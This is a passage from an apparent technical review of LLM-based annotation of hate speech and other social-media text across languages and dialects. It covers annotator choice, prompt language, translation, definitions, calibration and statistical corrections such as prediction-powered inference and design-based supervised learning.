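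Amin and colleagues acknowledge that communities affected by high-stakes decisions may need to take part directly, even where an LLM could predict their average answer well.

Members of a group also disagree with one another, and a targeted group isn't always the most sensitive to attacks on it. Giorgi and colleagues compared how group members and outsiders labelled posts about the group. The labels differed significantly for 16 of 29 groups. Ten of these groups flagged more hate than outsiders did, and six flagged less.

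Projects usually settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote, which can cancel the benefit of recruiting a varied set of people. Suppose a tenth of a project's annotators speak AAE and three randomly chosen annotators label each post. AAE speakers will hold at least two of the three votes on only 2.8% of posts. If every AAE speaker recognises a phrase as harmless and everyone else takes it as an insult, the majority label will be wrong 97.2% of the time. If AAE speakers make up 30% of the annotators, it will still be wrong 78.4% of the time.

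A project can avoid this by sending posts in a dialect to people who speak it. It can also store all the labels instead of just the winning one. Piot and Parapar describe a research tradition called perspectivism, which keeps several valid interpretations of a text instead of choosing one. A student classifier can then learn that 20% of annotators found a post hateful. But the percentage doesn't show who objected. Two objections out of ten could come from two unusually strict annotators or from the only two members of the group under attack.

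### Does recruiting speakers change the labels or the classifier?

There is good evidence that the choice of annotators changes some labels. In Piot and Parapar's data, the kappa between human groups ranged from 0.645 to 0.863, so the groups agreed on most comments but not all. Giorgi and colleagues found that teenagers and young adults generally flagged less hate than other annotators, while middle-aged and older people flagged more. Most differences between groups were mild, but a few were large. On posts about visually impaired people, for example, atheists agreed with other annotators little more than chance would predict.

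These studies compared annotators of English posts by age, religion and similar characteristics, but not by whether they were native speakers. The effect of fluency could be larger, because someone who doesn't know a dialect can misunderstand the words as well as judge them differently. Sap and colleagues' annotators found fewer AAE tweets offensive once they knew which dialect the tweets were in, which suggests that knowledge of the dialect matters, but that experiment didn't compare speakers with non-speakers either.

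Some further indirect evidence comes from Amin and colleagues, who found that people predicted their own group's reactions to toxic comments more accurately than another group's. The gap in accuracy was much larger when women predicted men's judgements than when men predicted women's, so an outsider's disadvantage depends on which groups are involved.

The evidence on trained classifiers is weaker. Giorgi and colleagues, Piot and Parapar, and Amin and colleagues examined labels or estimates but did not train a classifier on each group's answers. Giorgi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Geva, Goldberg and Berant in which data generated by a few crowd workers lacked diversity, which affected how well models handled new data. By contrast, Piot and Parapar cite a 2023 study by Orlikowski and colleagues in which adding annotators' demographic details did not significantly improve models that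 predicted individual annotators' labels.

A direct test would collect labels for the same tweets from AAE speakers and non-speakers, train identical student models on the two sets of labels, and score both models against the judgements of other AAE speakers. Because a classifier normally outputs the more likely label, the students could differ much more or less than the labels do. If non-speakers flagged a harmless phrase 60% of the time and speakers flagged it 40% of the time, only the student trained on non-speakers' labels would flag it. If the rates were 40% and 20%, neither student would flag it, so recruiting speakers would not change those decisions.

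## Can a different prompt, prompt language or translation fix the labels?

A new prompt can correct some of an LLM's labels, but it usually leaves most errors in place and makes some correct labels wrong. Instructions in the text's language help some models and hurt others. Translating the text into English helps a small LLM most in low-resource languages, though the translation can lose the detail that determines the label. Worked examples and fuller definitions often raise average accuracy, but there is little evidence that they narrow the gap between languages.

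### Instructions in the text's own language

A project that labels Swahili posts can write its prompt in Swahili or in English. Many projects choose English because it has tended to score higher. According to *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), Etxaniz and colleagues found this for multilingual models in 2024. The usual explanation is that LLMs are trained on far more instructions in English. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) tested two open models and found that English prompts scored higher than prompts in the language of the data. It infers from those scores that models may use English as an internal intermediate step even when the text is in another language.

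The advantage of English instructions can be small. In *Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis to Detect Social Challenges* (2025), they raised GPT-4's F1 by 1.0% on Sepedi tweets and 1.5% on Setswana tweets. The advantage can also disappear when the prompt improves. In *NER4all or Context is All You Need* (2025), switching from German to English instructions raised recall by 5% when the task was to find names in historical German texts, but the difference was insignificant once the researchers had written a fuller prompt.

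Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, found the same pattern across 20 languages. Six open models decided whether a social media post matched a claim that fact-checkers had already examined. When the prompt was only a question, most models did better with it in English, and Qwen3 14B lost 9.2 points of macro-F1 with it in the text's own language. Once the prompt also described the task, models scored 2.0 points higher on average with prompts in the text's own language. With ten worked examples as well, all six models did slightly better in the text's own language.

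That 2.0-point average comes entirely from two versions of Google's Gemma 3, which gained 6.4 and 10.9 points. The other four models lost 1.3 points on average. The larger Gemma scored 66.4 after its gain, while the much smaller Qwen3 8B scored 77.8 with English instructions. A project using Gemma would have gained more by switching models than by changing the language of the instructions.

In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026), four open models scored the same texts, in 27 languages, from 1 to 5. Instructions in the text's own language raised Gemma's average score by 0.83 and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Aya's scores for Yoruba fell by 2.16 points. Most of these texts were reference answers written by people, so such a drop probably reflects worse judgement. Part of Gemma's increase may be a recovery from the oddly low scores it gave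 under the basic English prompt.

The researchers also had human ratings for machine translations involving African languages. Three of the four models came slightly closer to those ratings when the instructions were in the text's language instead of English, but Aya's correlation with them fell from 0.33 to 0.22. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated prompts, so bad translations may explain part of the drop.

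Pita (2026), in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, tested whether AMALIA, Portugal's publicly funded Portuguese-language model, could find comments that took a moral stance on authority among 748 Reddit comments adapted into European Portuguese. Its F1 was 0.711 with Portuguese instructions and 0.654 with English ones, but this comparison was descriptive. Pita had registered a prediction about a related measure, how well the model's labels could be rebuilt from the separate parts of the definition. On that measure, the difference between the two instruction languages was not statistically significant. Two much larger multilingual models beat AMALIA with English instructions, scoring 0.770 and 0.753.

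The prompt's language may matter little for larger models. In *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP*, Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) had six models look for human rights violations in Russian and Ukrainian Telegram posts and in English news reports. They tested the same texts with prompts in different languages, including Lingala and Burmese. The standard deviation of F1 across prompt languages was less than 0.03 for Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, but 0.15 for Mistral-7B. When the prompt was in Lingala or Burmese, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged more than 80% of the texts that described no violation.

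Nemkova and colleagues attribute the stable models' stability to their later training rather than their size. Their experiment can't separate the two effects, because the unstable models were also small. In more than 80% of the other languages, even the answers from Claude and DeepSeek, two of the stable models, differed significantly from their answers to the English prompt.

A change of prompt language harms a student classifier most when it shifts every label the same way. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) found such a shift in two models, which underestimated the severity of depression with Chinese prompts compared with English ones. A student trained on the labels from the Chinese prompts would learn to underestimate severity too.

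Mixing languages in a prompt may be a reasonable compromise. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) combined English instructions with example phrases in the language of the text, which improved macro-F1 by up to 0.04 over prompts written in one language.

### Translating the text first

A project can also translate each post into English and have a model label the translation. This works if the model gains more accuracy from working in English than it loses to translation errors.

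Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, tested the method on toxic text in 17 languages. They used trained classifiers and an LLM judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which received only a short request to answer "toxic" or "not toxic". They compared the classifiers with each other by AUC (the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one) and with the LLM by accuracy.

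| Method using a translation | Compared with | Translation method won in |
|---|---|---|
| English classifier | Ready-made classifier on the original text | 13 of 16 languages |
| English classifier | Classifier trained on matching data in that language | 3 of 7 languages |
| LLM judge | Same LLM on the original text | 6 of 7 low-resource languages |
| English classifier | LLM judge on the same translation | 6 of 7 low-resource languages |

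The first result makes translation look somewhat better than it is. The researchers picked the best combination for each language after seeing the scores, and using four translation systems gave translation more chances at a high score. When they used the same classifier for both methods, translation still scored higher in 12 of 16 languages. A project with no training data in its language therefore has a good reason to try translation, while one that already has a classifier trained on similar posts is usually better off keeping it.

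Translation had opposite effects on the language gap for the two kinds of labeller. Trained classifiers gained more in languages with plenty of web text and good translation systems, so translation could leave Amharic further behind German. The LLM judge, Llama 3.1 8B, gained most in low-resource languages, probably because it handled the original text so poorly that even a rough English version was an improvement. It is a small model from 2024, and an LLM that handles the original well has less to gain from translation.

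An LLM used as the translator may also refuse to translate abusive posts. It will mainly refuse the texts the project is looking for, and a classifier that receives a refusal in place of a slur will probably label the post harmless. Bell and colleagues trained Llama further on translation, which lowered refusals in every language. When people checked a sample of texts the original model had seemed to refuse, the retrained model had translated them all. The extra training improved toxicity detection mostly in high-resource languages and could reduce it in low-resource ones.

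Translation has mixed results with larger LLMs. In *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society*, Milano, Plum and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could find beliefs about language, such as a fear that Luxembourgish is dying out. They used 1,524 sentences from news comments in Luxembourgish, which has about 400,000 speakers. Translating the sentences into English raised GPT-5's weighted F1, in which larger categories count for more, from 0.558 to 0.596, but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 0.537 to 0.490. Correcting the translations by hand did not clearly help further, so simple translation mistakes were probably not the main obstacle.

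A correct translation can lose sarcasm, as a phrase from that debate illustrates. Luxembourgish speakers quote "En français, s'il vous plaît" ("In French, please") to complain about service staff who won't speak Luxembourgish. In a Luxembourgish comment, the switch into French carries the sarcasm. If a translation system turns the whole comment into English, only a polite request remains, and an LLM may miss the complaint. This example is only an illustration, and Milano and colleagues did not record such an error.

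Translation can likewise remove a dialect's distinctive features. That might keep the dialect itself from affecting an LLM's labels, but it could also turn a friendly use of a rude word into an insult.

In *CulturALL* (2026), which tests models on tasks rooted in particular cultures, accuracy also fell, from 44.5% to 36.4%, when the researchers translated the prompts into English. They suspect that translation diluted the cultural context. Translation can also mislead people. For *Pushback in a Haystack*, a lead annotator suggested labels after reading English translations, and native speakers sometimes changed them.

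### Adding worked examples

A labelled example can show an LLM where a project sets the boundary between labels, which an instruction may leave vague. Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025), in *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*, tested this in eight languages other than English. They tried more than a dozen kinds of prompt on four open LLMs, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Some prompts defined hate speech, some asked for step-by-step analysis, and some told the model to act as a moderator. All the instructions were in English. The prompts with examples included up to five hateful and five harmless posts from the same dataset as the test posts.

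For comparison, the researchers trained two smaller BERT-type models on each dataset. The table gives each approach's best macro-F1 on real posts.

| Language | Trained classifier | Prompt without examples | Prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 92.7 | 76.2 | 81.8 |
| Spanish | 82.8 | 64.8 | 68.9 |
| German | 80.4 | 67.5 | 77.6 |
| Italian | 79.7 | 75.9 | 76.6 |
| Portuguese | 73.2 | 73.4 | 73.7 |
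| Arabic | 70.3 | 70.6 | 67.4 |
| Hindi | 59.2 | 53.8 | 54.9 |
| French | 51.6 | 55.6 | 52.2 |

The trained classifiers scored higher in five languages and prompting scored higher in three. Adding examples to the prompt raised the score by 10 points in German but lowered it by about 3 in Arabic and French. The prompting scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report whichever prompt did best on the test posts, while a real project would have to choose one beforehand.

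The ranking reversed on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences that each target a particular difficulty, such as negation or a slur used harmlessly. Prompting beat the trained classifiers in all seven languages tested. In French, prompting scored 84.6, compared with 26.6 for the better classifier. Such a low score suggests that the classifier gave nearly every sentence the same label. It had learned patterns from one collection of tweets that were little use on sentences written for another purpose.

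Prompting was most useful where labelled data was scarce. One of the trained classifiers, XLM-T, needed roughly 100 to 200 labelled posts to match prompting in Spanish and 600 to 700 in German. In Portuguese, Arabic, French and Italian, prompting still matched or beat XLM-T when the classifier was trained on 2,000 posts.

Examples alone were unreliable. On Spanish posts, Qwen scored 62.3 with a plain question, 45.3 with ten examples, and 68.9 with ten examples and a request for step-by-step analysis. On Portuguese posts, adding a definition to the ten examples cut Qwen's score from 70.4 to 47.6. Hasan and colleagues' Bangla test, which used prompts at four levels of detail, also suggested that wording can greatly affect some models' results.

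The examples in a prompt probably need to come from the language being labelled. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes an LLM trained on English hate-speech tasks and tested on other languages. The model did notably badly on slurs, which differ between languages. Prompt examples affect a model much less than training does, but English examples also cannot show it which words are slurs in Turkish.

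### Giving a fuller definition

"Toxic" can mean several things. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), an essay by three Caltech researchers, gives the example of a player who tells another "you are awful at this". A gaming company might count that as toxic because it disrupts the game, but under a definition of hate speech it would be harmless because it attacks no protected group. An LLM that receives only the word "toxic" has to use the meaning it learned in training.

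Milano and colleagues tested definitions and examples separately on the Luxembourgish comments, with these weighted F1 scores:

| Prompt | o3 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category names only | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| With examples | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| With definitions | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| With both | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Definitions helped the two larger models more than examples did, and GPT-4o improved a lot. Most sentences belonged to no category, which inflates the overall scores. When every category counted equally, o3's best score was only 0.57.

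A definition can also create a new systematic error. The definition of "identity" mentioned the Luxembourgish word for "our" as a possible sign of national feeling. Some models then applied the label to sentences that used such words without expressing national feeling, and cited the words in their explanations. Human annotators had found the clue useful because they could tell when it didn't apply.

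Longer definitions suit some models better than others. When Pita added the definition of authority to the English prompt part by part, AMALIA's F1 fell from 0.672 to 0.551 on a pilot set of 300 texts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b improved from 0.753 to 0.778 on the full set.

The largest test is in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* by Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), the paper behind the Caltech essay. Nine LLMs labelled texts from five datasets covering tweets, gaming chat, news comments and online forums. The models first received only the category name, then the dataset's own definition. In other runs, the researchers deliberately supplied a definition from a different dataset. Each model also rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

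The correct definition raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. It changed 11.3% of the labels. There were only two labels to choose from, so each change either fixed an error or created one. The net gain of 1.7 points means that the definition fixed roughly 6.5 labels in every 100 and made about 4.8 wrong.

The models also followed definitions that were wrong for the task:

| Definition supplied | Accuracy | Share of texts flagged | Average confidence |
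|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for the dataset | 82.0% | Reference | 88.1% |
| Hate speech on Twitter (narrow) | 78.5% | 12.1 points too low | 88.1% |
| Hate speech in Fox News comments (narrow) | 82.6% | 7.2 points too low | 90.6% |
| Toxicity in gaming (broad) | 76.4% | 13.1 points too high | 88.5% |

A project that put the wrong definition in its prompt could not detect the mistake from the model's confidence. The models were most confident with one of the wrong definitions, which also gave slightly better accuracy than the correct one. Casanova and colleagues suggest that this definition may have been closer to the concept of toxicity the models had already learned, or to how annotators had applied the label in practice.

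Across the prompts with added definitions or examples, the models corrected only 34.8% of the mistakes they had made with the category name alone. They corrected about half of the mistakes made with 60% to 70% confidence, but a fifth of those made with more than 90%. In a separate test, the models corrected 18.7% of their mistakes after three rounds of help, ending with a request to reconsider.

The paper describes a simple check to run before labelling starts. The researchers asked each model to explain the category in its own words, then measured how close the explanation was to the dataset's definition. Models with closer explanations tended to label that dataset more accurately (a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets). Because the check needs no labelled texts, it would be useful in a low-resource language, but the study did not compare languages or dialects.

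### Fewer errors without a narrower gap

A prompt can raise the average score and leave some languages further behind, as happened in Ghorbanpour and colleagues' tests. Adding examples raised the average of the best scores on real posts from 67.2 to 69.1, while the gap between the best and worst languages grew from 22 points to 30. The datasets differ in difficulty, but the gap also grew on HateCheck, which tests similar abilities in each language. It went from 20 points to 24 as the average rose from 78.9 to 81.4, with German gaining 6 points and Hindi none.

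Of these changes, translating the text before labelling is the most likely to narrow a language gap, but only when the labeller is an LLM that handles the original language badly. For trained classifiers, translation is more likely to widen the gap. Writing the instructions in the text's own language doesn't consistently help or hurt. Definitions improve labels modestly in most tests, but it is still unknown whether they help Tamil more than English.

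The evidence that better prompts can fix labels is even weaker for dialects. A definition of hate speech doesn't explain that "finna" means "about to". Adding an example of a harmless post that uses the word might correct that mistake, but not mistakes on other dialect words. Casanova and colleagues' results suggest that a better prompt will seldom change the label if the LLM is confident that the word is an insult. In Okpala and Cheng's test, LLMs judged AAE more harshly when the prompt named the dialect. Persona prompts mostly failed to reproduce the judgements of the groups they described.

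Choosing a prompt also requires labelled data, because the best prompt differed by model and language in nearly every study. A project without such data may have to use a prompt that someone else tested in English.

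## Can calibration and a small set of human labels correct what remains?

A few hundred human labels can correct an overall estimate based on an LLM's labels, such as the share of hateful posts, even if the LLM is badly biased. They can also bring the LLM's confidence closer to its accuracy in each language. Neither correction fixes the individual labels that a student classifier learns from. To make the student fairer, someone has to find the mislabelled texts and change their labels or their weight in training. Most studies of these corrections did not test that.

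### Adjusting the balance between labels

An LLM can lean towards one label regardless of the text. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 four labelled film reviews as examples and changed only their order, and accuracy ranged from 54% to 93%. The model tended to repeat labels that were common among the examples or appeared near the end of the prompt. It also favoured label words that are common in its training text.

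Their remedy, contextual calibration, needs no further human labels:

1. Write the usual prompt, including the worked examples.
2. Put "N/A" where the review would go. An unbiased model should give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8% and "negative" 38.2%.
3. For each real review, divide the probability of each label by the probability that label received for "N/A".
4. Choose the label with the larger result.

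Suppose the model assigns a review a probability of 58% for "positive" and 42% for "negative". Dividing gives 0.94 and 1.10, so the label changes to "negative". "Positive" now needs a probability above 61.8% instead of 50%. The method raised the accuracy of GPT-3 and its predecessor GPT-2 by up to 30 percentage points.

The assumption behind the second step fails for hate speech. "N/A" is harmless, so a good model might give it a 2% probability of being hateful. Contextual calibration would then flag every post that the model scores above 2%.

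*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar failure in tasks that compare two texts. If "N/A" replaces both the question and the answer, the two match, and the model favours the label for a match. The paper's method replaces the probabilities for "N/A" with the model's average probabilities over a batch of real, unlabelled texts. It beat earlier methods on average across 13 tasks, but it also works best when the labels are about equally common. If a model gives posts a 12% probability of being hateful on average, the method will flag every post above 12%.

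### Why one cut-off cannot fix errors tied to a word

With two labels, both methods only move the cut-off between them, by the same amount for every text, so the ranking of the texts stays the same. Suppose an LLM gives a harmless post containing "finna" an 80% probability of being hateful, and gives a real threat 70%. No cut-off labels both correctly, because one below 70% flags both posts, one above 80% flags neither, and one in between flags only the harmless post.

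Matching the overall label rate has the same weakness. If an LLM flags 12% of posts and only 10% are hateful, a project can raise the cut-off until 10% are flagged. The "finna" posts have high scores, so they stay flagged, while hateful posts with borderline scores drop out.

### Confidence scores outside English

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues point out that their method is not calibration in the statistical sense, which means matching a model's confidence to its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure the mismatch as expected calibration error. They group labels by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group.

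*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this error for eight families of fairly small models on multiple-choice questions. Llama 3's error was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in 14 other languages, where the model was generally underconfident. Aya was overconfident in every language. Qwen3, which was trained on 119 languages, had almost the same error in English (12.1%) as in other languages (13.7%).

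A model can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. Llama 3's calibration error was 8% in Yoruba, compared with 14% in French, but it answered only 27% of the Yoruba questions correctly. With four options, guessing would give 25%. The model was fairly well calibrated because it had little confidence in its guesses.

The method of obtaining a confidence score also matters. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared several methods in seven languages. The probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers were the best calibrated, and asking it to state its confidence as a number worked worst.

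*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* by Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reports the most useful test for a labelling project. They tested 25 models trained to give a probability for each possible answer, on tasks such as identifying a request's purpose or judging whether a text is toxic. Across 13 other languages, accuracy was on average 3.5 points lower than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. In Tamil, accuracy was 7.8 points lower and confidence was 5.0 points lower.

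Projects often accept an LLM's confident labels and send the rest to people. For each model, Du and colleagues found the confidence level above which 95% of English answers were correct. With the same cut-off in Tamil, only 90% of accepted answers were correct, so the share of errors doubled. Setting a separate cut-off for each language with human-labelled items largely solved this:

| Human labels per language | Accuracy of accepted answers, average outside English |
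|---|---|
| None (English cut-off) | 92.5% |
| 50 | 93.7% |
| 200 | 94.7% |
| 500 | 94.9% |

The stricter cut-offs create more work for people. The models' confidence met the cut-off for 85% of items in English but only 60% in Tamil, so a Tamil project would have to review 40% of its texts by hand, compared with 15% for an English one.

Du and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, using 500 labels per language to soften or sharpen each model's probabilities. This reduced calibration error from 4.1% to 2.9% but changed no labels, because each model's most likely answer stayed the same.

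It also did not help the models tell right answers from wrong ones. A correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 89% of the time in English and about 85% in Tamil. Wrong labels with high confidence still get through, as they can with entropy filtering.

### Correcting a total with known error rates

A researcher who wants only the share of hateful posts can correct the total without correcting each label. Suppose 10% of posts in language X are hateful. The LLM catches half of them and correctly clears 97% of harmless posts, so it wrongly flags 3%. The share it reports is:

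0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.077, or 7.7%

If the researcher knows the LLM's error rates, the calculation can run backwards:

corrected share = (reported share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

The result depends on the error rates used in the formula. Suppose the researcher has tested the LLM only in English, where it correctly labels 90% of hateful posts and 95% of harmless ones.

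| Error rates used | Calculation | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.7% |
| English | (0.077 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) | 3.2% |
| Language X | (0.077 − 0.03) / (0.50 − 0.03) | 10.0% |

The English correction makes the estimate worse because it assumes that the LLM misses few hateful posts and that most of its flags are false alarms. In language X, the LLM misses half of the hateful posts.

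Even the right correction does not change the labels. In a corpus of 10,000 posts, 500 hateful posts are still labeled "harmless" and 270 harmless posts are still labeled "hateful". A student model trained on these labels would learn from the same 770 errors.

The estimates of the error rates must also be precise. If the researcher estimated the false positive rate in language X as 2% instead of 3%, the corrected share would be 11.9%. Measuring a rate of 3% to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 harmless posts. And if an LLM flags hateful and harmless texts equally often, as GPT-4o did with Amharic comments, the formula's denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

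### Prediction-powered inference

A researcher can avoid borrowed error rates by having people label a random sample of the same corpus. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, uses the sample to measure how far the LLM's total is off. Counting each "hateful" label as 1 and each "harmless" label as 0, the formula is:

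estimate = average LLM label on the remaining texts + average of (human label − LLM label) on the sample

Suppose the LLM labels 7.7% of posts in language X as hateful, and people label 500 randomly chosen posts. They find 25 hateful posts that the LLM missed and 13 harmless ones that it flagged. The average difference is (25 − 13) / 500, or 2.4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 10.1%.

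The 95% margin of error, for *n* human-labelled texts and *N* others, is:

1.96 × √(variance of (LLM label − human label) / *n* + variance of the LLM labels / *N*)

When *N* is large, the first part dominates. An accurate LLM rarely differs from the human annotators, so that part is small and the estimate is precise. A poor LLM still gives an estimate that is right on average, but with a wider margin of error.

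Despite this guarantee, PPI does worse than using the 500 human labels alone if the LLM's labels are only weakly related to the human ones, as Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) show in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. An improved version, *PPI++* (2023), multiplies every LLM label in the formula by a number called λ ("lambda"). At 0 the estimate uses only human labels, and at 1 it is ordinary PPI. The method chooses the value that gives the smallest margin. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the LLM is biased.

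These are the margins for the two languages in the example, with 500 human labels, 100,000 other posts and a true share of 10% in both:

| | Human labels only | PPI | PPI with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | ±2.6 points | ±2.0 points | ±1.8 points |
| Language X | ±2.6 points | ±2.4 points | ±2.2 points |

With the best λ, the LLM makes 500 human labels as useful as about 1,120 in English but only about 690 in language X. The correction is valid in both languages, but it saves less labeling work in language X, where annotators are probably harder to find.

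PPI has conditions that a labelling project can easily break. The human-labelled sample has to come from the same corpus as the LLM-labelled texts, so English labels can't correct Tamil totals. The researcher also can't reuse labels that helped to improve the prompt, such as the 250 per task that Pangakis and Wolken used to revise theirs. Song and colleagues call this reuse "double-dipping". The LLM would appear more accurate on those texts than on the rest, and the margin of error would be too small. They also found that every method gave biased results when the chance of having a true value depended on the value itself, as it would if annotators skipped the posts they found most offensive.

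### Design-based supervised learning

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents design-based supervised learning (DSL), which extends the idea to questions such as whether men post more hate speech than women. DSL also lets researchers have people label some kinds of text more often than others, as long as they set each text's chance of selection and keep it above zero.

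The researcher first trains a small model to predict the human label from the LLM's label and other facts about the text. To prevent double-dipping, the model that makes a text's prediction never trains on that text. Each text then gets a corrected value:

corrected value = prediction + (R / π) × (human label − prediction)

R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π ("pi") is the text's chance of selection.

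Suppose the prediction for a post is 0.2 and π is 5%. If nobody labels the post, its value stays at 0.2. If a person labels it hateful, the value becomes 0.2 + 20 × 0.8, or 16.2. If a person labels it harmless, the value becomes 0.2 − 20 × 0.2, or −3.8. These values are meaningless for a single post but correct on average. For a hateful post, 95% of 0.2 plus 5% of 16.2 is 1, and for a harmless post, the same average is 0.

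The researcher then runs the statistical analysis on the corrected values. With enough data, the estimates centre on the true values and their margins of error are reliable, however biased the LLM is. Egami and colleagues say the method does not suit projects that need a label for each document, or projects whose texts differ from those available for human labelling.

The tests covered 18 datasets. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, when using 100 human labels to estimate how common each category was. The LLM was Flan-UL2, an older Google model.

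| Task | LLM accuracy | LLM labels only | Human labels only | DSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Type of hate speech | 35.9% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

DSL removed nearly all the bias, but for toxicity and hate speech it was hardly better than using the 100 human labels alone. For emotion, the uncorrected labels had the smallest typical error, but their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time, so a researcher would have been too confident in the result.

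*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared DSL with PPI on four datasets of English or German text. DSL's estimates were usually closer than PPI's to those obtained when humans labeled every text. On a misinformation dataset, however, DSL did worse than the small set of human labels alone, and the researchers could not explain why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 human labels. Egami and colleagues' estimates worked with 100, probably because they estimated a single percentage, which is easier than estimating the five numbers in this test.

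As Zaghouani points out, DSL needs human labels in the very languages where a shortage of annotators led the project to use an LLM.

It also treats those labels as correct, which is a problem if the annotators misread a dialect. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds expert review. Ordinary annotators label a random sample, and experts review a random part of it. One correction uses the experts' decisions to fix the annotators' labels, and another uses the result to fix the LLM's. In simulations, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the experts' labels.

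Many projects send experts only the texts that annotators disagree on. Chew and Williams's method also requires experts to review some of the texts that annotators agree on. This can catch dialect words that both annotators misread, if the experts know the dialect.

### How often do LLM labels lead to a false conclusion?

Uncorrected labels are especially risky for comparisons between groups. Suppose 10% of posts in each of two dialects are hateful and an LLM catches 80% of them in both, but wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts in one dialect and 15% in the other. It will label 12.5% of posts as hateful in the first dialect and 21.5% in the second. Labelling more posts with the LLM makes this false difference look more certain.

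In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. "Hacking" refers to the choices researchers make when setting up an LLM. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science and 2,361 comparisons that a researcher might make, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They labelled the texts with 18 LLMs and several prompts per task, then checked whether each conclusion matched the one from human labels.

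GPT-4o, the best model, had an overall error risk of 31%. Its labels produced a significant difference between groups in 26% of cases where human labels showed none. Where human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. The smallest models had an overall risk of 50%. These models are now old, so current ones may do better.

Even highly accurate models could lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, a model with an F1 of 96% did so in 16% of comparisons. A researcher who tried every model and prompt could find a significant difference in 94% of the comparisons where human labels showed none.

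Some of these changes are less serious than they sound. A small change in the data can move a result across the usual threshold for significance, and errors were most common near that threshold. Baumann and colleagues also treat the conclusion from human labels as the truth, although it comes from a limited sample of texts.

They then tested ways to use human labels:

- **Mixing them in.** Human labels replaced the LLM's where available, with no further correction. False differences remained common, at 30% to 38%.
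- **Using only 100 human labels.** False differences fell to about 10%.
- **Correcting the LLM's labels.** DSL also greatly reduced false differences. Confidence-driven inference, a related method that has people label more of the texts the LLM is likely to get wrong, brought them down to the intended 5%. But the corrections missed up to 60 percentage points more real differences than mixing did.
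- **Using only 1,000 human labels.** Overall risk fell to about 20%, lower than with any method that used LLM labels.

Baumann and colleagues conclude that collecting more human labels usually works better than correcting the LLM's labels. That may not apply to large corpora. Many of their datasets were small, and their test used human labels for up to 70% of the texts. An analysis of 70% of the human labels will tend to agree with an analysis of all of them. In a corpus of five million posts, 1,000 human labels cover only 0.02% of the posts, so the LLM's labels add more information.

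### Is the model wrong, or is the text ambiguous?

Before paying people to correct labels, a project needs to know which disagreements have a right answer. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose a small test. Two new annotators label about 20 to 40 texts under the same instructions as the LLM, and the researchers compare both with the gold labels. They attribute part of the LLM's error to ambiguity in the task:

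error due to ambiguity = LLM error × human error / (human error + LLM error)

If the LLM is wrong on 30% of texts and people on 20%, the formula used by Xu and colleagues attributes 12 percentage points of the LLM's error to ambiguity and the remaining 18 to the model itself. They apply it separately to near misses, such as a score of 3 instead of 2, and to larger errors. They recommend more worked examples if near misses dominate, and clearer definitions if larger errors do.

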